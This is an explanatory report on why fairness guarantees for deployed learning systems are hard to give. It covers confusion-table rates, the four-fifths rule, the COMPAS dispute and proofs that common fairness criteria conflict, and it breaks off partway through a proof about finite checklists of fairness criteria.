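# Why fairness guarantees are hard to provide for deployed learning systems

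## What a fairness guarantee claims and how it is measured

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people, such as women and men, comparably. This report covers decisions that come from learned models, which are programs that derive their rule for scoring people from past records instead of using one written by a programmer. Employers use such models to shortlist applicants, welfare agencies to select claims to investigate, and police forces to match faces against a watchlist. Usually someone sets a threshold, and the model flags everyone who scores above it.

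A model can be accurate on average and still perform badly for one group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that maximises profit while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training records reflect past discrimination in lending. Since overall accuracy hides this problem, regulators and researchers compare results across groups and ask the institutions that use the models for a fairness guarantee, which is an assurance that the comparison is satisfactory. What the guarantee means depends heavily on which numbers are compared.

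### Reading the rates off one table

Suppose a welfare agency runs a model over 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and investigators then check every claim, including those the model left alone. A "positive" is a claim the model flagged as faulty, and "true" or "false" records whether the model was right. These figures are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims, flagged (true positives) | 300 | 120 |
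| Faulty claims, not flagged (false negatives) | 200 | 80 |
| Sound claims, flagged (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Sound claims, not flagged (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |

This is a confusion table (or confusion matrix), and all the usual rates are fractions of its counts.

| Rate | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that truly has the outcome (here, a faulty claim) | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
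| Selection rate | Share of the group that the model flags | 400/1,000 = 40% | 160/1,000 = 16% |
| True positive rate | Among people with the outcome, the share flagged | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | Among people without the outcome, the share wrongly flagged | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 100/1,000 = 10% | 40/1,000 = 4% |
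| Positive predictive value | Among people flagged, the share who have the outcome | 300/400 = 75% | 120/160 = 75% |
| False discovery rate | One minus the positive predictive value | 25% | 25% |

The size of the disparity depends on the denominator. The model flags one in five honest claimants in group A and one in twenty in group B, so the false positive rate is four times as high in group A. As a share of everyone in each group, wrongly flagged people are two and a half times as common in group A. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who mistakes this share for the false positive rate will misjudge the disparity.

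Such mix-ups are common, partly because the vocabulary is unsettled. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) called the field's terminology and notation "wildly inconsistent", and the problem persists. For example, "equal opportunity" means equal true positive rates in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), but equal false positive rates in the lecture notes of the University of Toronto's *Fairness in Machine Learning*.

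Real agencies rarely have the whole table. Nisarg Shah points out in course slides on classification that nobody knows the true outcome when a model is in use. Often nobody finds out later either, because investigators seldom check the claims a model did not flag, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Without those rows, nobody can compute the base rate, true positive rate or false positive rate. The positive predictive value requires outcomes only for the flagged people, and the selection rate requires none, which helps explain why the selection rate is popular in hiring. Even in a complete table, the recorded outcome may not match the outcome of interest. Court records, for example, show who was rearrested, which is an imperfect proxy for who committed another crime.

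### Four criteria and the complaints behind them

A fairness criterion requires one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. Most of the debate is about four such criteria.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. It addresses a rejected applicant's objection that people like her are selected less often than others. The invented model fails this criterion because it selects 40% of one group and 16% of another.

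Equalized odds requires true positive rates and false positive rates to both be equal across groups. It addresses the complaint of a person wrongly flagged that innocent people in his group run a higher risk of being flagged. Where a flag means a place on a shortlist, it also addresses the complaint of a good candidate whom the model missed that good candidates in his group are missed more often. The invented model meets only the requirement on true positive rates, because it catches 60% of faulty claims in both groups but its false positive rates are far apart.

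Predictive parity requires positive predictive values to be equal across groups. This matters to an official who acts on flags and needs them to be equally trustworthy for every group. Here the model meets the criterion exactly, with a value of 75% in each group.

Calibration within groups requires that, in every group, a fraction s of the people given a score of s have the outcome. It applies to the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold, and it matters to an official who needs 0.7 to mean a 70% chance for everybody. Calibration is easy to confuse with predictive parity, but it also covers people below the threshold. Among the claims that the invented model does not flag, a third are faulty in group A (200 of 600) and under a tenth in group B (80 of 840). If the model issued only two scores, one for flagged claims and one for the rest, no single value of the lower score could be right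 for both groups, so the model would fail calibration even though it satisfies predictive parity.

Different complaints arose together in the case of COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica obtained COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida. According to the University of Toronto notes, it found that Black defendants who were not rearrested had more often been labeled high-risk, and the company behind COMPAS replied that the scores were equally predictive across races. Both claims were right. The criteria conflict when base rates differ, so an institution generally has to choose whose complaint to answer.

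All four criteria concern groups. Individual fairness, a separate tradition, requires that similar people receive similar predictions. Somebody has to define "similar" for each use, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues report that this difficulty has kept individual fairness less common in applied work. The guarantees that institutions offer are nearly always about groups.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

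The impact ratio, used in employment law to measure unequal selection rates, is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 men and 40 women advance to interview. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8.

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies adopted in 1978. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. In the example, the impact ratio for women is exactly 0.8. If only 39 women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is evidence of adverse impact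 under the rule.

The 0.8 threshold has exceptions in both directions, so it is not a pass mark. Under the text codified by the EEOC (2024), enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruiting drive made the pool of applicants unusual. Where numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. The exception for small numbers matters in the example above. If men and women had the same chance of advancing, luck alone would produce a gap of ten or more people in about one such round in six.

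The ratio also depends on which outcome counts as selection, so a published ratio means little unless the reader knows which outcome was used. Selection is a benefit in hiring but a burden in the welfare example. If being flagged counts as selection, group B's impact ratio is 16/40, or 0.4, even though group B is better off. If being left alone counts instead, group A's ratio is 60/84, or about 0.71.

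The EEOC extended this approach to software in May 2023 with *Title VII and AI* (2023), which discussed how existing requirements under Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, may apply to AI selection tools. Federal support for the approach has since weakened. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers towards decisions based on race. The opinion still allows statistics as one piece of evidence that an employer discriminated on purpose. The federal government's personnel office then dropped the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective July 31, though NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*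 (2026) notes that the EEOC's version remained valid for private employers at that point.

The EEOC intends to withdraw its version too. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would not change Title VII, under which private plaintiffs can still sue over unequal effects. It also would not bind states and cities, some of which are adding their own requirements. New York City, for example, mandates bias audits of hiring tools. The impact ratio is therefore likely to stay in use as a measurement whatever happens to the federal rule.

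### Six parts of a guarantee

Here is a claim of the kind a vendor might print in a brochure: "Our screening tool has been audited and is free of bias." And here is a claim that somebody could check:

> For applications to warehouse jobs in Ohio received during 2027, the tool's true positive rates for women and men differ by no more than 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

The longer sentence specifies a criterion (equal true positive rates), the groups (women and men), a population (applicants for warehouse jobs in Ohio), a tolerance (3 points), a confidence level (95%) and a period (2027). A full guarantee needs all six. The brochure includes none of them and implies only that some measurement was made.

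Leaving out the criterion is the most serious omission. An auditor who checked the invented welfare model for predictive parity would find no gap, while one who checked false positive rates would find a fourfold gap, and both could report their results accurately. A careful guarantee also states the calculation, because even the name of a criterion can be too loose. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe equalized odds as requiring both true positive and false positive rates to match, but their formula averages the two gaps with their signs, so a ten-point gap in true positive rates would cancel a ten-point gap in the opposite direction in false positive rates.

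A fairness result for one set of groups does not guarantee the same result for another. COMPAS scores were calibrated by race in the sense the company had in mind, but according to the University of Toronto notes, women reoffended less often than men with the same score, so a given score overstated a woman's risk relative to a man's. "Free of bias" could therefore describe the comparison by race but not the comparison by sex. Findings about women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole also do not establish how the tool treats Black women.

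The population matters because a fairness audit, as the term is used here, measures a system against stated fairness criteria at one time and on one set of data. The people the system is used on may differ from the people in that data. Any such difference, whether in the people or in the conditions, is called distribution shift, and it can change every rate in the table even when the model stays the same. For example, testing a tool on office applicants in one state does not guarantee that it will be fair to warehouse applicants in another.

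No real system will show exactly equal rates, so a guarantee also has to state how large a gap it allows. Formal definitions often require only that the difference be "approximately" zero, without saying how close. The four-fifths rule does set a limit, allowing a shortfall of up to a fifth. How large a gap is acceptable depends on how much a mistake harms the people concerned, so it can't be determined by mathematics alone.

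The confidence level accounts for the chance that the test sample misrepresents the population. At 95%, a system whose true gap exceeds the tolerance would pass the test at most one time in twenty. Standard audits often don't account for this sampling error. Ferrara describes the usual audit as comparing one number, computed on a test set, with a fixed threshold, and argues that this raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones.

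The period a fairness guarantee covers is perhaps the hardest part to honour. Without continued measurement, applying a 2026 measurement to 2027 requires assuming that the applicants, the jobs and the model will stay sufficiently alike. A vendor that retrains its model every few months has already broken part of that assumption.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

No single kind of evidence supplies all six parts. A mathematical proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet, so it can show that no such system can satisfy a certain combination of criteria. But measuring a particular system requires data. A statistical test then gives the tolerance and confidence level that the data can support, provided the sample resembles the population in the claim.

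Controlled experiments are the best way to learn about causes. Researchers can change one thing, such as the repair applied to a model or the mix of people in the test data, and hold the rest fixed. They can then attribute any difference in results to that change, though only under the conditions of the experiment. An audit studies a real system without this control. It can show what the rates were for the people in its data, but usually little about what caused those rates. Testing the same system twice under different conditions gives some idea of how much an audit result depends on the test.

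A pilot runs the model on live cases for a limited time. It can expose distribution shift that historical data would hide, but it often covers few cases. Operating records come closest to what a guarantee is meant to cover, because they describe the people the system affected. However, they only become available after decisions are made, and they usually lack true outcomes for anyone the system did not flag.

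## Proofs that common fairness criteria conflict

### The COMPAS dispute in figures

The dispute over COMPAS between the news organisation ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind the tool, began in 2016. Several researchers then proved that, in general, no tool could have satisfied both sides unless it predicted perfectly or the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and compares it with new arrests over the next two years. These are its counts for Broward County, Florida, with the rates that follow from them:

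| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, score of 5 or more | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, lower score | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, score of 5 or more | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, lower score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

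ProPublica's main complaint was that the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also failed to flag 48% of the white defendants who were later arrested, compared with 28% of the Black defendants who were.

*Response to ProPublica*, published under Northpointe's later name, Equivant, states that the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Northpointe based its case on the last row of the table. Black and white defendants whom COMPAS flagged were about equally likely to be rearrested, so a judge could interpret the flag the same way for both. ProPublica answered that judges are the product's customers, and that the results look very different to defendants whom the tool wrongly classified as future criminals.

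### An identity that links the rates

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings are connected, using only the definitions of the rates. For a group of N people with base rate p, TPR, FPR and PPV denote the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the positive predictive value.

1. In this group, N × p people have the outcome. The model flags a share TPR of them, which makes N × p × TPR true positives.
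2. Among the people it flags, a share PPV have the outcome and a share 1 − PPV do not. Each true positive therefore comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives on average.
3. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. There are N × (1 − p) people without the outcome. Dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

> FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

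If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their false positive rates can differ only through p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome, so different base rates mean different false positive rates.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 30%, and a model has a positive predictive value (PPV) and a true positive rate of 0.7 in both. In the first group, 500 people have the outcome and the model correctly flags 350 of them. For its PPV to be 0.7, it must flag 500 people in total, so 150 of the 500 people without the outcome are flagged, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group, the model correctly flags 210 of the 300 people with the outcome and flags 300 people in total. The other 90 are among the 700 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of 12.9%. The first group's rate is higher because having more true cases leads to more flags, and therefore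 more false positives, among fewer people without the outcome.

An institution can move this gap to another rate. The table shows three models for the same two groups, each of which makes two of the rates equal:

| Rates held equal | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate and positive predictive value | 70% and 70% | 30% and 12.9% | 70% and 70% |
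| False positive rate and positive predictive value | 30% and 70% | 12.9% and 12.9% | 70% and 70% |
| True positive rate and false positive rate | 70% and 70% | 30% and 30% | 70% and 50% |

The one exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly. It has a false positive rate of zero and a PPV of one in every group, and its true positive rates can be equal across groups even if it misses many cases. Real screening tools rarely avoid false positives entirely.

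The identity also gives a rough idea of how much of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates was unavoidable. The odds of rearrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. With equal PPVs and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. It was higher because COMPAS correctly flagged a much larger share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants, which also meant more false positives. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants offset only part of this.

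That split depends on base rates, which ProPublica's dataset overstated. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in how ProPublica built the dataset put the overall two-year reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of the corrected 36.2%. The error also affected the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and true positive rates, so it does not undermine ProPublica's central finding.

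Changing the cutoff does not remove the disparity in error rates between Black and white defendants. Chouldechova found that COMPAS approximately met predictive parity at ProPublica's cutoff and at every stricter one, but that the error rates stayed unequal across the whole range. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as a prediction of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk.

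Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap could affect sentencing. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount of time to a defendant's sentence, then among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is that extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added ten months, the 21-point gap in Broward County would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend received sentences about two months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

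### The theorem about scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns flags, which depend on a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They required calibration within groups and two further conditions, which they called balance: people who have the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who do not have it. Balance is a fairly weak version of equalized odds for scores, because it compares only averages.

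Scores lie between 0 and 1. In each group, let p be the base rate, x the average score of people without the outcome, and y the average score of people with it.

1. Consider everyone in a group with a score of 0.7. Calibration means that 70% of them have the outcome, so their scores add up to the number of them who have it. This holds at every other score too. The scores of the whole group therefore add up to the number of people in it with the outcome, and the average score is p.
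2. The average score is also (1 − p)x + py, because a share 1 − p of the group averages x and a share p averages y. Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).
3. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 30%, this means that x = 1 − y and also that x = 3/7 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if 1 − y is zero.
4. In that case y is 1 and x is 0. No score can be above 1 or below 0, so everyone with the outcome has a score of exactly 1 and everyone else has a score of exactly 0. The predictions are perfect.

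The same steps work for any two different base rates. If the base rates are equal, the two equations in step 3 are identical and have many solutions. One solution gives everybody the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but doesn't distinguish between people. Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but a model can still violate any of them.

The proof applies to scores from any source, including a learned model, a points system or a judge's estimates, whether or not the method uses group membership. The theorem therefore still holds after removing race from the inputs or switching to a different kind of model.

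### Why every pair of criteria conflicts

Researchers often sort group criteria into three families. Independence, or demographic parity, requires the decision to be unrelated to group membership. Separation, or equalized odds, requires the decision to be unrelated to group membership among people with the same true outcome. Sufficiency requires people with the same score or decision to have the outcome at the same rate in every group. Calibration within groups implies sufficiency. For a yes-or-no flag, sufficiency requires predictive parity and equal outcome rates across groups among people the model did not flag.

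Each pair of families is compatible only under special conditions:

| Pair | When a model can satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Equal base rates, or flags unrelated to the outcome |
| Independence and sufficiency | Equal base rates |
| Separation and sufficiency | Equal base rates, or perfect prediction |

Start with independence and separation. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If the true positive and false positive rates are the same in both groups, subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

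> gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

McNamara (2019) proves this in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*. Under equalized odds, the gap in selection rates between groups is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which means that the model flags people with the outcome no more often than people without it. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an invented mortgage example in which TPR equals FPR. A bank preselects 30% of experienced workers and 30% of young workers, and in both groups it selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. The bank satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, but its selection is no better than a random draw at identifying who would repay.

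McNamara's formula also shows how far equalized odds moves a model towards demographic parity. For any useful but imperfect model, TPR − FPR lies between 0 and 1, so under equalized odds the gap in selection rates is smaller than the gap in base rates. In the last row of the earlier table, the selection-rate gap is 0.4 × 20, or 8 points. By contrast, COMPAS had a 24-point gap in selection rates and a 12-point gap in base rates.

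Independence and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ between groups. Under sufficiency, the same share v of flagged people and the same share u of unflagged people have the outcome in both groups. A group with selection rate q then has base rate qv + (1 − q)u, so equal selection rates would imply equal base rates. Even a perfect model cannot satisfy both criteria, because it selects each group at its base rate. Predictive parity alone is easier to combine with demographic parity. In the two groups of 1,000, a model could flag 400 people from each group, 280 of them correctly. But the unflagged people would then include 220 true cases in one group and 20 in the other.

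The COMPAS dispute involved the conflict between separation and sufficiency. Among flagged people, the odds of having the outcome are p/(1 − p) multiplied by TPR/FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If the groups have equal error rates, as separation requires, but different base rates, these odds differ between the groups unless FPR is zero, and sufficiency fails. Among unflagged people, the odds are p/(1 − p) multiplied by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), which also differ unless TPR is one. Both exceptions hold only for a model that makes no mistakes.

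*The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017) proves a similar conflict for another intuitive measure, harshness, which is the number of people flagged for each person who has the outcome. A model that equalises this ratio across groups cannot fully meet separation or sufficiency when base rates differ. COMPAS flagged about 114 Black defendants for every 100 who were rearrested, and about 88 white defendants for every 100. Miconi also notes that an institution can equalise single rates from different families. The worked example with 70% throughout does this. Harshness, PPVs and true positive rates are equal, and the whole disparity is in the false positive rate and the error rate among people the model does not flag.

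### Keeping calibration and one equal error rate

An institution might decide to keep calibration and equalise only one kind of error across groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) analyse this option in *On Fairness and Calibration*, assuming that each group already has the best calibrated scores anyone can produce for it. Nobody can then lower the worse-served group's errors, so the only way to equalise is to raise the other group's errors.

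The method replaces the scores of randomly chosen people in the better-served group with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because the outcome occurs at the group's base rate in a random sample of its members. But the scores become less informative, and the errors increase.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and that people without the outcome have average scores of 0.24 in A and 0.15 in B. To raise B's average to 0.24, the institution has to replace 60% of the scores in B with the group's base rate of 0.30, since (0.24 − 0.15)/(0.30 − 0.15) = 0.6. The people whose scores are replaced lose their individual predictions. Among people in B who do have the outcome, the average score falls from 0.65 to 0.44. Their counterparts in A average 0.76, so the gap between the groups grows from 0.11 to 0.32.

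No other method can avoid this, because step 2 of the Kleinberg proof shows that, for any calibrated score, fixing either x or y determines the other. A different method could choose the people who lose out in a less arbitrary way, but the group's average errors would be the same. Pleiss and colleagues also prove that adding a second equal-error condition brings back the impossibility.

Sometimes a calibrated score cannot equalise even one type of error between groups. Suppose group B has a base rate of 0.30. The least informative calibrated score gives everyone in the group 0.30, so if people without the outcome in group A average more than that, no calibrated score for group B can match them. Pleiss and colleagues found that matching the average COMPAS score of Black defendants who did not reoffend would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than uninformative. On a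 dataset for predicting income, they could equalise the errors for women and men with high incomes, but the gap for people with low incomes widened. Only on the third dataset, on heart disease, did the adjustment do little harm, and there the two groups' weighted errors were nearly equal to begin with.

Pleiss and colleagues find their randomised solution hard to defend in health care or criminal justice. They recommend improving predictions for the worse-served group with more data or better inputs, which would relax the assumption that causes the conflict.

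### Weaker forms of calibration

Calibration is a strict condition, so a weaker one might be compatible with equal error rates. One candidate is base rate tracking, which the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022. It requires the average score minus the base rate to be the same in every group. If one group's base rate is 10 points higher than another's, its average score must be 10 points higher too. The idea is that a tool should treat groups differently only to the extent that they differ in what it predicts.

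In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show that base rate tracking is weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalised odds. Their example of the difference between base rate tracking and calibration has two groups of three people, with base rates of 2/3 and 1/3. Everyone in the first group has a score of 5/6, and everyone in the second has a score of 1/2. The tool tracks base rates because the groups' scores differ by 1/3, as their base rates do, but it is badly calibrated because the scores are 1/6 too high in both groups.

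The conflict with equal error rates follows from the quantities already defined. The average score minus the base rate is (1 − p)x + py − p, which equals x − p(x + 1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, this difference can match across groups only if the base rates are equal or x + 1 − y is zero, which again means perfect prediction. Stewart and colleagues prove the same for a version that compares ratios instead of differences.

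Reich and Vijaykumar propose calibrating the score and equalizing error rates in the yes-or-no decision based on it. This is possible, and some institutions may find it attractive. But by Chouldechova's identity, the decisions will still have different positive predictive values, so for an official who sees only the decision, a flag will indicate different risks for different groups.

### How much a small tolerance helps

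So far the criteria have required exact equality, which no institution expects. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that the impossibility results therefore matter much less in practice than people assume. They say that many models can satisfy several criteria at once if an institution accepts gaps of a few percentage points.

Part of their evidence is a formula for false positive rates, true positive rates and overall accuracy. With base rates of 30% and 50% and a tolerance of 5 points on each measure, it implies that three quarters of all conceivable combinations of error rates qualify. However, half of the qualifying combinations belong to models that do no better than chance. Equal accuracy is also easier to satisfy than predictive parity, the criterion that Northpointe defended.

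Bell and colleagues had no formula for predictive parity, so they used a solver to count the combinations on a grid. With no tolerance, combinations existed only where base rates were equal. The number of combinations rose from 3,640 to 199,314 as the tolerance grew to 10 points. At a tolerance of 5 points, there were many combinations for base rates up to 20 points apart, with the most when both rates were near 50%. There were also more combinations for more accurate models.

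Whether allowing small differences between groups helps depends on the model an institution needs. Suppose the agency wants PPVs and true positive rates within 2.5 points of 70% for the earlier groups, whose base rates are 50% and 30%. Even with the most favourable use of this slack, the false positive rates are 25.6% and 15.0%, which is well outside a 5-point tolerance. The agency can meet that tolerance by catching fewer cases. With true positive rates of 30% and 35%, and the same slack in the PPVs, the false positive rates fall to 11.4% and 7.2%. But the agency then misses about two thirds of the true cases. Because the false positive rates are low, a gap within the tolerance can still be a large ratio, and innocent people in the first group are 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as those in the second.

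Bell and colleagues also ran an experiment on five real datasets, covering school tests, loans, diabetes and US census records. For 32 combinations of an outcome and a grouping of people, they checked whether any set of people could be selected while keeping the gaps between groups small in all three rates. Only 3 combinations had no such set. The overall base rate mattered as well as the base-rate gap between groups. For a German test in Ukraine, with pass or fail outcomes compared between rural and urban students, the gap was 18 points, the overall base rate was 11%, and no set worked. For long commutes in New York, compared by race, the gap was 21 points, but sets across a wide range of sizes worked because the base rates were closer to 50%.

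The solver in that search used everyone's true outcome to choose people, which no model in use can do. Its success shows that a nearly fair selection is mathematically possible. A learned model has to select people from what is known about them beforehand, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find one that would make such a selection. They also counted a combination as feasible if it worked for at least one selection size, however small. For diabetes risk compared by sex, where the base rates differed by 45 percentage points, it worked only when the solver selected 5% to 10% of patients.

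Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool which nearly meets their three fairness conditions must either predict nearly perfectly or serve groups with nearly equal base rates. This is consistent with Bell's findings, because "nearly" is a loose requirement. Morgan and Pass (2019) state in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* that the permitted departure from perfect prediction or equal base rates grows with the square root of the tolerance. The square root of 0.05 is about 0.22, so a small tolerance may allow a considerable gap in base rates, although the exact amount depends on constants and on how the tolerance is defined.

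An institution has less room to satisfy conflicting fairness criteria together as it compares more groups. Bell and colleagues show that the base rates of subgroups, such as women of one race, differ at least as much as those of the larger groups that contain them, and usually more.

### What the theorems leave open

Reducing one gap does not always widen another. In the first worked example, raising the PPV and the true positive rate from 70% to 90% in both groups lowers the false positive rates to 10% and 4.3%. The gap between them falls from 17 points to 6, and no other gap appears. The theorems describe a limit, and a badly built model can be so far from it that every measure has room to improve. Some disparity is unavoidable when base rates differ, but a particular disparity may still be avoidable. Miconi warns against using the incompatibility to excuse obvious injustice.

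The theorems also take the recorded outcomes as given. Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The records will show base rates of 30% and 20%. An auditor using these records will run into the conflict, even though the groups reoffend at the same rate and a tool could mathematically treat them equally with respect to actual reoffending. Nobody could confirm that it did, because the only data are the arrests. McNamara raises this concern about profiling, which can distort the reoffending figures for the people it targets. The proofs cannot establish how much of the gap in Broward County has such a cause, because that is an empirical question.

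### Which criteria fairness requires

A conflict between two criteria is less troubling if one of them has little to do with fairness. Much of the argument since 2016 has been about which criteria are relevant to fairness.

A judge can use predictive values to assess how likely a prediction about a defendant is to be correct, while false positive rates measure how likely an innocent defendant is to be wrongly flagged. Miconi thinks false positive rates deserve special weight in criminal justice, where an old maxim holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

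One argument for calibration concerns how officials use a tool's scores. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means a higher risk in one group than in another, an official has an incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group. Morgan and Pass built on this point by proving that, outside the usual exceptions, either the tool has unequal error rates or, for some decisions, a rational official who uses it will do better by taking group membership into account.

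The model with equal error rates in the earlier table is an example. Its flags are right 70% of the time in one group and 50% in the other. A judge who knows these figures and detains anyone with a risk above 60% will detain the flagged people from the first group and release those from the second. The judge's decisions therefore have unequal error rates, even though the model's are equal. An institution could forbid judges to use group membership, but judges would then knowingly make less accurate decisions.

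Despite this result, Morgan and Pass regard calibration itself as a standard of accuracy more than of fairness. Stewart and colleagues discuss a similar view. They separate calibration into the demand that a score correspond to the same outcome rate in every group and the demand that this rate equal the score. If 20% of the people with a score of 0.8 reoffend in each group, the tool meets the first demand and fails the second. One could call such a tool inaccurate but even-handed, or object that overstating everybody's risk is unfair to everybody. Stewart and colleagues leave the question open, but they note that their theorem may bear more directly on fairness than the original, because base rate tracking keeps the part of calibration that concerns equal treatment.

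They conclude that base rate tracking and equal error rates cannot both be necessary for an algorithm to be fair. This seems right if an imperfect algorithm can be fair at all. Someone who finds both conditions compelling could instead conclude that no imperfect algorithm is fair to groups with different base rates. Since the theorems apply equally to human judgement, that view would imply that most human predictions are unfair too.

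Critics object to demographic parity because even a perfect predictor would violate it whenever base rates differ between groups. Defenders answer that the recorded differences may result from discrimination, and that a tool that reproduces them helps perpetuate them. McNamara doubts that either side will win, because they fundamentally disagree about how far institutions should redistribute opportunities.

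The choice of fairness criterion, including which error rates to equalize, also depends on how the tool is used. Chouldechova finds demographic parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending but well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may call for it. Amsterdam's fairness measures conflicted when it piloted a welfare screening model. The city was using the model to choose whom to investigate, so wrong flags were an obvious harm. When a risk score is used to decide who gets help, the people with the strongest complaint are those who needed help but were missed, which is a reason to prioritize equal true positive rates.

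## Proofs about longer checklists and smaller groups

An institution that has chosen one fairness criterion may worry that its tool is unfair in a way the criterion misses. It could add more criteria or apply the same one to more groups. Neither step can certify fairness in general, but both can support narrower guarantees.

### Why no finite checklist is complete

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that passing a finite list of criteria cannot guarantee that two groups are alike on every possible criterion. The title refers to the game's slogan about catching them all, because any finite list misses some criterion.

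Suppose an employer knows each applicant's test score and years of experience. Men and women have the same average test score, but men average three more years of experience. On a graph with test scores running across and experience running up, the difference between the group averages is an arrow pointing straight up. Each criterion tests one direction, and the groups pass if the arrow does not extend in that direction. The groups therefore pass a comparison of average test scores, which tests the horizontal direction, but a comparison of average experience would reveal the gap.

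On a flat sheet of paper, two criteria in different directions are enough, because an arrow that extends in neither direction has no length. But two averages do not fully describe a group. Two groups can both average five years of experience when everyone in one has five years, while half the people in the other have none and half have ten. Each additional way groups can differ adds a dimension. If the data can take infinitely many values, there are infinitely many dimensions, and a finite checklist always leaves some untested.

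The formal version gives each criterion a test function, which assigns a number to every person. The groups pass if the average number is the same in both. For demographic parity, the number is 1 for people the model selects and 0 for everyone else. A standard technique, the kernel mean embedding, turns each group's data distribution into a vector, so that two groups have the same vector only if their distributions are identical. Let δ be one group's vector minus the other's. Each test function is also a vector v, and the gap between the groups' averages is the dot product ⟨v, δ⟩.

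> If the groups' distributions differ and ⟨v₁, δ⟩ = … = ⟨vₘ, δ⟩ = 0, then some criterion v perpendicular to v₁, …, vₘ has ⟨v, δ⟩ > 0.

The proof takes three steps:

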